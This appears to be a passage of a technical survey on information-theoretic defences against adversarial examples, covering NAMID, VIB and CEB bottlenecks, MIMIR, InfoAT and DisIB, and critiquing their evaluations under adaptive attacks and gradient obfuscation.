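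Regularisation is a plausible explanation because adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls late in training while the training loss keeps decreasing. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, describe this problem and add a loss that does not estimate mutual information. They pass each image through a diffusion model trained to generate images, and the loss uses cosine similarity to align the classifier's features for the perturbed image with the diffusion model's features. On a WideResNet-34-10 network, the added loss raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.62% to 89.18% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 55.27% to 57.71%.

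Huang and colleagues also ran the kind of control that would help with NAMID. They kept the alignment loss but took the target features from a network with the same design as the diffusion model's encoder, trained to classify noisy images. With a million synthetic training images, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the 63.35% they got without alignment. So an extra loss does not always help, and its effect depends on the target features.

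The equivalent for NAMID would be to replace the estimators with untrained networks of the same design, or with an ordinary detector trained to separate clean from perturbed outputs. If the untrained networks worked as well, the gain would come from regularisation in general. If only the detector matched NAMID, the gain would come from recognising attacked outputs, and mutual information would be only one way to do that.

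Other additions to adversarial training have produced larger gains. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) changes how strongly a network's internal units respond. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, this improved CIFAR-10 accuracy against an ensemble of attacks by 4.99%, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. The result shows that methods quite different from NAMID can also improve standard adversarial training, though it doesn't explain why NAMID works.

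### An attack that uses the estimators

An attacker who knows how NAMID works could add the estimators to the attack, even though the finished classifier doesn't contain them. For example, the attacker could look for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximises

L(h(x + δ), y) + c · [ Eₙ(h(x + δ)) − Eₐ(h(x + δ)) ]

The first part is the usual loss on the correct label y. The second part, weighted by c, rewards outputs that the estimators would score as clean. An image would count as robust only if the model still classified it correctly under AutoAttack and under this attack at every value of c tried, including 0.

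This attack would test whether NAMID protects only against perturbations whose effects its estimators can detect. Training teaches the classifier to avoid wrong outputs with a high adversarial score, but the last term penalises wrong outputs much less if they look clean, so the attack should search for those. It could also follow the estimators' gradients if the gradient of the usual loss were no longer useful. If accuracy fell to the level of standard adversarial training, NAMID's gain would have depended on the attacker ignoring the estimators.

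Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, designed attacks around a particular defence, a classifier that assigns an image to the class with the nearest prototype (a typical set of features). The classifier partly recomputes these prototypes from the other images in the batch. The prototypes depend on abrupt decisions about which class each image belongs to, which gives standard attacks misleading gradients. Wang therefore made attacks against two smoother substitutes, one of them the original classifier without the prototypes, and also ran Square Attack on the real system. Wang reports the lowest robust accuracy from any of these attacks. NAMID has no such abrupt steps, so it should be easier to attack, but testing it still requires attacks designed around it.

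A 2023 doctoral thesis independently evaluated NAMID. Its abstract describes an extensive evaluation on CIFAR-10 and MalImg, a collection of malware files converted to images. The thesis also introduced an attack called MI-Craft and compared it with PGD for generating adversarial examples. The abstract describes both NAMID and MI-Craft as effective, but it gives no accuracies and doesn't explain how MI-Craft works, so it doesn't show whether NAMID's gain survives an attack on the estimators.

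Later work has mostly taken up the general idea, as in MIMIR, Xu and colleagues' method for training vision transformers. An ordinary masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden parts of images. MIMIR did better than pre-training with one and then doing adversarial training with ten-step PGD. It also did better than adversarial versions of that pre-training. But MIMIR uses a different network, loss and training schedule from NAMID, so its success doesn't replicate NAMID's.

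### NAMID beside current results

NAMID's robust accuracy was low for its type of network, even in 2022. Its best result under AutoAttack was 44.42%, in combination with MART. RobustBench lists two ResNet-18s from the same year, trained without extra images, at 51.06% and 52.48%. It also lists the one-step network of Wong and colleagues, a close relative of ResNet-18, at 43.21%. That is 4.2 points above Zhou and colleagues' standard baseline, even though the baseline had the advantage of ten-step PGD. Ordinary training choices can therefore affect robust accuracy more than the information loss does, and NAMID might have improved a better-trained baseline by less.

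The best networks are now far ahead. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies at 8/255.

| Network | Synthetic training images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAMID with MART, ResNet-18 (2022) | none | 78.38% | 44.42% |
| RobustBench leader, WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Vision transformer ViT-L/2 (2025) | 50 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| Vision transformer ViT-B/2 with diffusion features (2026) | 50 million | 95.13% | 72.03% |

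The ViT-L/2 result comes from Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. It is higher than the RobustBench leader's figure, but Bunzel notes that the robust CIFAR-10 models on that leaderboard date from 2018 to 2024. The ViT-B/2 is from Huang and colleagues. Wang reports that adding the prototype classifier to an existing network raised its score from 74.1% to 76.4%, but under a different set of attacks. The change also lowered the network's clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%.

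Most of this progress comes from more training data and larger networks. Wu and colleagues trained the smaller ViT-B/2 with different mixtures of real and synthetic images. Its accuracy against PGD-40 was 56.85% with real images only and 73.77% when 90% of the images were synthetic. Training a larger network for longer then raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.31% to 74.97%.

The ceiling on robust accuracy is probably below 100%, because some perturbations within the budget also fool people. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) introduced the network that leads RobustBench and examined the 2,629 test images it got wrong under AutoAttack. A small group of people and GPT-4 judged the clean and perturbed versions. Their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the perturbed versions, and the study classed 727 of the images as invalid. It estimates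 that average human accuracy under attack is about 90%, close to the limit it predicts for networks trained on ideal synthetic data.

An auxiliary loss may help less on networks this strong. Huang and colleagues' alignment loss raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.4 points without synthetic data, but by only 0.7 on a ViT-B/2 trained with 50 million synthetic images. Zhou and colleagues tested NAMID only on ResNet-18s without synthetic data, so it is unknown whether its smaller gains would hold on a larger network trained with synthetic data.

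## Limiting what a network keeps about its perturbed input

NAMID is designed to distinguish natural from adversarial information and treat them differently. An older approach uses a penalty to limit how much information a network keeps about its whole input, in the hope that the network will keep what identifies the class and drop everything else, including any perturbation. On its own, this penalty has given image classifiers little robustness against strong attacks. Combining it with adversarial training has given good results, but the penalty accounts for only a small part of them.

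### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 1999. Let X be an image, Y its label and Z an internal representation of the image (in this section, Z is not the final output). Training minimises

−I(Y;Z) + β · I(X;Z)

The first term rewards information about the label. The second charges for everything the representation keeps about the image, and β sets the price.

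Nobody can compute these quantities for photographs, and I(X;Z) is normally infinite in a network without noise. The variational information bottleneck (VIB), from 2017, gets around both problems. Its encoder turns an image into a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of Z, then draws Z at random from that normal distribution. A decoder predicts the label from Z. The loss is

average of [ −ln q(y|z) + β · ln( p(z|x) / q(z) ) ]

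Here q(y|z) is the probability the decoder assigns to the correct label, p(z|x) is the encoder's distribution, and q(z) is a fixed normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of the second logarithm is the upper bound on I(X;Z) that Poole and colleagues describe.

The penalty for a coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats. It is zero if the encoder gives every image a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes the coordinate pure noise. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the penalty is 2 nats. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 gives the decoder a more precise value but raises the penalty to 3.8 nats.

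The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), from 2020, replaces q(z) with a separate normal distribution for each class:

average of [ −ln q(y|z) + e^(−ρ) · ln( p(z|x) / q(z|y) ) ]

This penalty is an upper bound on I(X;Z|Y), the information Z keeps about the image beyond its label. VIB also penalizes information about the label, although a classifier that is always right about ten equally common classes must keep at least ln 10, or 2.30 nats, of it. In CEB the encoder's noise has a fixed standard deviation of 1, so the penalty is half the squared distance between the image's mean and its class's mean. It is zero if all images of a class share one mean, however far apart the classes are. Lowering ρ makes the bottleneck stricter by raising the penalty's weight, from 0.05 at ρ = 3 to 0.37 at ρ = 1.

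### Why a bottleneck might discard perturbations

A perturbation doesn't help to identify the class, so keeping information about it adds to the training penalty without improving the prediction. The noise in Z should also help, because a perturbation that moves the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation barely changes the distribution the decoder receives.

Both arguments have a gap because VIB and CEB normally train on clean images. The penalty then depends on how the encoder spreads out those images and does not limit how far a small perturbation can move the mean. An encoder could put clean cats and clean dogs into two tight clusters and still send a perturbed cat to the dog cluster.

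Applying the penalty to perturbed images would not be enough either. By the data processing inequality, a cap on I(X̃;Z) also caps I(N;Z). But the cap must let Z keep 2.30 nats about the class, and an attacker needs no more than that to choose among ten answers.

### Bottleneck models under stronger attacks

In early work, Ian Fischer and Alexander Alemi, who introduced CEB, reported that it could beat adversarial training against PGD with no loss of clean accuracy. Alemi then joined Korshunova, Stutz and others in a more sceptical study, *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021). They trained VIB and CEB networks without adversarial examples and attacked them in several ways.

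On MNIST's handwritten digits, VIB networks did much better than an ordinary network against the one-step attack. But some VIB networks beat the 10% accuracy expected from guessing even when the perturbation budget was 0.5. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so an attacker with that budget can turn every image solid grey, and no classifier should do better than guessing. The gradient-based attack was therefore not finding the most harmful perturbations.

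Korshunova and colleagues then ran 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.2, from more and more random starting points. An image counts as robust only if every attack run fails. As they added restarts, the VIB networks' accuracy fell to zero. With a budget of 0.1, enough restarts made the VIB networks less robust than the ordinary one.

Restarts matter this much only when a single run is unreliable. If each run has a 20% chance of fooling the network on a given image, one run fails on about 80% of images, but twenty runs all fail on only about 1%. But on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, different starting points led to nearly the same loss.

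For CIFAR-10, the researchers used a ResNet-18 with a bottleneck on top and trained each version with ten random seeds. Some of the ordinary networks, which had no defence, were more accurate against 20-step PGD with one start than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for adversarial training. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

A stronger set of attacks combined two versions of AutoAttack's PGD, each with five restarts, and MultiTargeted, which targets each wrong class in turn, with ten restarts. The ordinary networks' accuracy dropped to 0%. The CEB networks' accuracy varied widely between seeds and reached 15.8% at best. Zhou and colleagues' weak baseline, a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, reached 39.01% under AutoAttack.

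Even 15.8% may be too high, because all the attacks in this set follow gradients. Plots of this network's loss around several test images show large flat regions, where gradients are of little use to an attack. Some CEB networks did clearly better than the undefended ones, but Korshunova and colleagues could not explain why results varied between seeds. They called their results inconclusive about whether bottlenecks are better than no defence.

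### A bottleneck can keep the fragile feature

Korshunova and colleagues designed a problem to see what a bottleneck keeps when there are no misleading gradients. It has two features and two equally common classes, +1 and −1. The first feature lies between 0 and 10 for one class and between −10 and 0 for the other, so its sign always identifies the class and is usually hard to flip. The second lies between −1 and 1, and its sign is right 90% of the time. An ideal bottleneck would keep 1 bit, the sign of the first feature.

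The trained VIB classifier used both features, so an attacker could lower its accuracy by shifting the second feature by 1, which is enough to reverse its sign. The researchers suggest that the training procedure, the approximate loss or the competition between its two terms might be responsible, but don't settle on a cause.

A second problem, taken from earlier work on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, shows that an ideal bottleneck could also fail. One feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Another 100 features each have a mean of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.6 reverses the evidence from all 100 but can't flip the sign of the first.

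Korshunova and colleagues expected compression to favour the single strong feature. Their VIB classifier was more robust than a linear one, but only when it sampled Z at random instead of using its mean. The expectation is doubtful, because the sum of the 100 weak features has the right sign 99.9% of the time. That sign carries 0.99 bits about the label, compared with 0.71 bits for the sign of the strong feature, and storing either sign takes 1 bit. A bottleneck with room for 1 bit should therefore keep the sign of the fragile sum. In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, that sum is a useful but non-robust feature.

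### Checks for gradient obfuscation

The bottleneck results fit a familiar pattern. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner listed five signs that a defence obfuscates its gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples (where a gradient-based attack has failed).
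- A larger budget doesn't make attacks more successful.

The VIB networks that beat guessing at a budget of 0.5 showed a version of the third sign.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not catch every case, but many later papers treated a defence as cleared if it showed none of the signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in parametric noise injection, which had passed all five checks. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns how much to add during adversarial training.

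Because the network draws fresh noise on every pass, each gradient that PGD computes is partly random. An attacker can reduce this randomness by computing the gradient several times at the same point, with different noise, and following the average. Popovic and colleagues averaged over 25 draws for a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, and over five draws for DeiT-S, a vision transformer, on all 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracies at a budget of 4/255 for networks with one noise level per layer.

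| Network | Clean | PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.12% | 50.94% | not needed |
| ResNet-50 with noise | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S | 65.04% | 27.24% | not needed |
| DeiT-S with noise | 68.77% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

The noise lowered the ResNet-50's robustness by 6 points, although it had seemed to raise it by nearly 10. In every variant they tested, the noisy network did worse than the plain one against PGD with averaged gradients. They recommend adding this attack to the checks, but note that it too may miss some cases.

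VIB and CEB also draw random numbers inside the network, so the warning applies to them. An attack that follows a single random gradient is a weak test of a noisy network, even if the defence shows none of the five signs.

### Pre-training with an information penalty

MIMIR, the training method for vision transformers, puts the penalty into a stage before adversarial training. Vision transformers usually need much more data than convolutional networks and are hard to train adversarially from scratch, so a good starting point helps a lot. For each batch of images, Xu and colleagues pre-train as follows:

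1. Divide each image into patches and hide a random 75% of them.
2. Perturb the visible patches with a one-step attack from a random start, in the direction that makes reconstruction worse.
3. Pass the perturbed patches through the encoder to get the representation Z.
4. Let a decoder reconstruct the clean image from Z.
5. Update both networks to reduce the reconstruction error plus λ times an estimate of I(X̃;Z).

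After 800 pre-training passes through the data, they discard the decoder, add a classification layer and adversarially train the whole classifier. Each pre-training pass takes relatively little compute because it skips the hidden patches.

They mostly use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) for the estimate. HSIC is high when similar inputs tend to have similar representations, and it needs no critic. With suitable settings it is zero only when the variables are independent, like mutual information, but its values are not in nats.

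Besides claiming that natural and adversarial information add up, Xu and colleagues justify the penalty with two bounds. Both involve the chance that an ordinary classifier gives different labels to the perturbed image and its reconstruction. They want this chance to be high, because the label for the perturbed image is probably wrong. The first bound uses Fano's inequality to show that the chance must be high when the reconstruction keeps little information about the perturbed image. But if the reconstruction keeps none and ten labels are equally common, the chance is 90% because the reconstruction is unrelated to the image, so it doesn't help a classifier.

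Under the second bound, the information in bits is at most about the entropy of the perturbed images' labels minus twice this chance. The bound relies on the Hellman-Raviv inequality, which holds for the best possible decoder but not for every classifier. Suppose there are ten images, one from each class, an attack shifts every predicted class up by one, and the autoencoder reconstructs every clean image perfectly. The labels then always differ, so the bound is about 3.32 − 2 = 1.32 bits. The representation actually has 3.32 bits, since it identifies the image, so this autoencoder removes the effect of the attack completely without reducing the information.

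The experimental case is stronger. Xu and colleagues compared MIMIR with the best earlier results for several network designs on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Accuracy was measured on 5,000 validation images under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Network | Earlier method | MIMIR |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 44.04% | 46.10% |
| ViT-B | 50.30% | 54.28% |
| ViT-B with convolutional first layers | 54.66% | 55.08% |
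| ConvNeXt-T | 48.60% | 48.76% |
| Swin-B | 56.16% | 55.90% |
| Swin-L | 59.56% | 59.68% |

For ViT-B, both methods used 300 passes of adversarial training with the same two-step attack. MIMIR also had higher clean accuracy, at 76.32% against 74.10%. Against AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 2, which neither stage of training had used, it scored 56.72% against 52.12%. MIMIR has almost no lead for the other designs, although the two Swin networks had only a half and a third as much adversarial training as the networks they were compared with.

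In the ablations, the information penalty seems to account for about 1.3 points of this gain. A ViT-S given two-step adversarial training reached 36.90% accuracy under AutoAttack after pre-training without the penalty and 38.16% after the same pre-training with it. On CIFAR-10, a small transformer reached 42.31% against PGD after ordinary masked pre-training, 46.28% after pre-training on perturbed patches, and 47.60% with the penalty added. Most of the gain therefore came from reconstructing clean images from perturbed ones.

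The gain from the penalty also depends on its settings. Xu and colleagues tried two estimators with three values of the weight λ each, and only two of the six combinations beat the 46.28% accuracy reached without a penalty. The HSIC estimator with the largest λ, 0.001, lowered accuracy to 43.17%. They used the best combination in their other experiments, so the 1.3-point gain may be slightly overstated.

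### Adaptive attacks on MIMIR

Xu and colleagues also designed two attacks around the defence, each with 100 steps. The first adds λ times the estimate of I(X̃;Z) to PGD's usual loss, so it looks for perturbations that cause errors and also raise the information. The second ignores the label and pushes the encoder's features for the perturbed image as far as possible from those for the clean one. The accuracies for ViT-B networks that had one-step adversarial training after MIMIR were:

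| Dataset | 20-step PGD | PGD with the information term | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.14% | 57.85% | 80.49% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 25.41% | 25.05% | 58.90% |
| ImageNet | 55.41% | 55.36% | 73.51% |

Neither attack is a demanding test. The first uses the same λ as training, 0.00001 in the main experiments. At that weight the extra term can hardly change the direction of the gradient, and the small drop in accuracy could come from the 80 extra steps. Much larger weights would have been more informative. The feature attack is weaker than plain PGD because features can change a lot without changing the predicted class.

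The AutoAttack results are better evidence against gradient obfuscation. On CIFAR-10, a ViT-S trained with MIMIR and standard adversarial training scored 56.63% against PGD and 53.18% against AutoAttack, a modest gap. Xu and colleagues also plotted smooth loss surfaces to rule out obfuscation, but those plots show how the loss changes with the network's weights. An attacker changes the image, so the relevant plots would show how the loss changes with the pixels.

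### Keeping what clean and perturbed images share

A more selective bottleneck keeps what the clean image and its perturbed version have in common and discards whatever only one of them contains. Yu, Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Learning Shared Information*, treat the two as different views of the same object. Let Z be the representation of the clean image and Z̃ that of the perturbed one. They split the information in Z with the chain rule:

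I(X;Z) = I(X;Z|X̃) + I(X;X̃) − I(X;X̃|Z)

The first term on the right is the information Z keeps about the clean image that the perturbed image doesn't contain. The last term is the information shared by the two images that Z has lost. The goal is to keep both terms small, along with the corresponding terms for Z̃.

Neither term is easy to compute, so they use bounds. The first is at most KL( p(z|x) ‖ p(z̃|x̃) ), which is small when the encoder gives the two images similar distributions. To limit the loss of shared information, they raise I(Z;Z̃). Added to the ordinary losses on clean and perturbed images, this gives

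α · loss(X̃) + (1 − α) · loss(X) + β · KL − λ · I(Z;Z̃)

where KL is the average of the divergences in both directions. The KL term alone could reach zero by mapping every image to the same point, and the information term discourages that.

The exact information quantities would help the defender little, because under a deterministic attack the clean and perturbed images usually determine each other, so neither contains unique information for the network to discard. The KL term still has an effect because it compares the positions of the two representations rather than the information in them. It works much like TRADES applied to an internal layer.

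An ablation with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 supports this reading. The two ordinary losses alone gave 45.57% accuracy against 20-step PGD. Adding the KL term raised this to 54.77%, and adding the information term raised it to 55.51%. Yu and colleagues used HSIC for the information term. When they tried MINE instead, accuracy was 52.18%, lower than with no information term.

Their main results contain a warning sign. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, were:

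| Training | Clean | 40-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 82.59% | 47.58% | 42.11% |
| TRADES | 81.83% | 52.04% | 49.54% |
| MART | 81.57% | 53.07% | 50.60% |
| Shared information | 81.87% | 54.30% | 57.40% |

Accuracy here was 3.1 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack should be the harder test, as it is for the other three methods. The same reversal occurred with a larger network on CIFAR-10. The likely cause is the random layer that Yu and colleagues added to compute the KL term. Noise can disrupt AutoAttack's adaptive steps, and the attack settings they list don't include averaging gradients over the noise.

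PGD already breaks 45.7% of the images, so the lead over MART is at most 1.2 points on these tests, rather than the 6.8 points measured with AutoAttack. An attack that averages gradients could reduce the lead further.

Atsague, Fakorede and Tian (2021), in *A Mutual Information Regularization for Adversarial Training*, applied a similar idea to the network's predictions. They added two terms to adversarial training: the mutual information between the predictions for the clean and perturbed images, and the average absolute difference between their logits. They report better robustness than earlier methods. The second term matters in principle because mutual information alone can't distinguish agreement from consistent disagreement.

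### High information and easy targets

In *InfoAT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), a different group from MIMIR's, gave more weight in training to images with high mutual information, because attacks on these images succeeded more often and needed smaller perturbations. They reasoned that a representation with a lot of information about an image also contains redundant and non-robust features, which an attacker can exploit.

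Mutual information describes a whole dataset, so they needed a substitute for single images. They chose the entropy of the softmax probabilities and argued that it is a lower bound on the mutual information. Their argument assumes that the image determines the prediction. The mutual information between image and prediction is then the entropy of the predictions across the dataset, which can't rank images because it is a single number for all of them.

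The softmax entropy of one image measures something else, how unsure the classifier is about it. If one drew the prediction at random from the softmax probabilities, then

I(X;prediction) = H(prediction) − average softmax entropy

and a higher entropy for single images would mean less information, not more. The experiment therefore shows that images on which the classifier is unsure are easier to attack. That is unsurprising, since they tend to lie close to the boundary between classes.

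Weighting such images more heavily could still be useful. With p for the softmax probabilities, the InfoAT loss is

loss(x̃) + λ · H(p(x)) · ‖p(x̃) − p(x)‖² − β · H(p(x̃))

The middle term keeps predictions stable under attack and gives more weight to images whose clean prediction is uncertain. The last term rewards uncertain predictions on perturbed images. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, InfoAT beat TRADES by 4 points against 20-step PGD (57.95% to 53.92%), but by only 0.08 points under AutoAttack (49.67% to 49.59%). InfoAT's clean accuracy was 1 point higher than that of TRADES.

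Xu and colleagues argued that InfoAT's robustness didn't come from gradient obfuscation, because many-step attacks beat the one-step attack, the loss surfaces were smooth, and InfoAT also led against black-box attacks. These checks make severe obfuscation unlikely, but they don't explain why most of the lead over TRADES disappeared under AutoAttack. NAMID's gain over standard adversarial training shrank similarly. Xu and colleagues also tried estimating the information with MINE, which gave one value per batch, and the best of those runs reached 57.76% accuracy against PGD, so knowing which individual images were uncertain added at most 0.2 points to the best result.

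### Two teachers

Some recent defences are named after the information bottleneck but replace its information terms. In information bottleneck distillation, a small student network learns from a larger, adversarially trained teacher. Copying the teacher's output probabilities replaces the term for keeping information about the label, and matching the teacher's internal features on perturbed images replaces the compression term. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues added a second teacher trained only on clean images (*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, 2026). In one version the student copies only the second teacher's probabilities for clean images, and in the other it also matches that teacher's features.

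They tested a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 against the one-step attack, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack. The second teacher raised clean accuracy from 83.25% to 84.08% in the first version and 84.02% in the second. Accuracy under AutoAttack stayed about the same, at 51.81% with one teacher and 51.69% and 51.89% with two. In another training set-up, clean accuracy again rose by about 0.8 points, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 0.4 points.

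This improvement in the trade-off is small, and it provides little evidence about bottlenecks. Matching a teacher's features doesn't limit information, because those features can contain any amount of detail about the image. Takahashi and colleagues also varied the student's size. With one teacher, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.29% with 1 million parameters to 53.52% with 21 million, a far larger effect than adding the second teacher had.

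### Disentangled bottlenecks for text

Attacks on text can't change words by tiny amounts, so they swap words for synonyms or introduce misspellings. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Text Defense*, argue that an ordinary bottleneck also squeezes out useful features. Their method, DisIB, gives the unwanted information somewhere else to go. One encoder produces robust features R and another produces the remaining features U, and training minimises

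−I(Y;R) − I(X;U,Y) + I(U;R)

The first term makes R predict the label. The second makes U and the label together sufficient to reconstruct the text (in practice, the average of its word vectors). The third keeps R and U from overlapping. The finished classifier uses only R.

To reduce the information that R and U share, a discriminator learns to tell matched pairs of R and U from shuffled ones. Like any discriminator, it may miss some of the information they still share.

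Xu and colleagues protected BERT, a widely used language model, and tested it on news topics (AG News), short film reviews (SST-2 and MR) and long ones (IMDB). The table gives accuracies under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones. "AT" means they also used FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that perturbs word vectors.

| Dataset | BERT | Ordinary bottleneck | DisIB | Ordinary bottleneck + AT | DisIB + AT |
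|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 18.0% | 70.8% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 87.7% |
| SST-2 | 5.6% | 24.2% | 29.1% | 23.9% | 45.7% |
| MR | 8.7% | 20.6% | 31.4% | 30.4% | 42.4% |
| IMDB | 1.2% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 54.5% | 84.6% |

The other three attacks, TextBugger, DeepWordBug and PWWS, gave broadly similar results. An exception was PWWS on IMDB, where DisIB without adversarial training scored 46.8%, below the ordinary bottleneck's 53.2%. Accuracy on clean text hardly changed.

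These gains are much larger than those bottlenecks alone have given image classifiers. Obfuscated gradients are unlikely to explain them, because these attacks mostly search by querying the model with altered texts. But the model's scores guide the search, so scores that react little to single words could mislead it in a similar way. An attack designed around the defence might also find more of the possible perturbations than a fixed search does.

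### With and without adversarial training

An encoder pre-trained with MIMIR can then be fine-tuned on clean images or adversarially, so the two can be compared directly. Pre-training on perturbed images with an information penalty left almost no robustness unless adversarial training followed. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a MIMIR-pre-trained ViT-S on clean CIFAR-10 images, it classified 95.95% of clean test images correctly but only 0.28% under PGD, compared with 0.29% after ordinary masked pre-training. On ImageNet, accuracy under PGD was 0.18% with MIMIR and 0.05% with ordinary masked pre-training.

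For image classifiers, CEB's best seed is the main evidence that a bottleneck can improve robustness without adversarial training, and that network was still far less robust than adversarially trained ones. With adversarial training, the information term added 0.7 to 1.3 points in the clearest ablations. In both MIMIR and the shared-information method, a larger part of the gain came from making the network treat a perturbed image like the clean one, which doesn't require estimating mutual information. For text models, bottlenecks alone gave large gains, but against narrower attacks.

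A network that depends less on its input may even be less robust. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) examined defences that make a network depend less on its input, with the aim of keeping its training data private. The defended networks tended to be more vulnerable to adversarial examples. These defences have a different aim from the methods above, so the result doesn't show that every bottleneck reduces robustness. But it fits the example with 100 weak features, in which the most informative single bit is also the easiest to attack.
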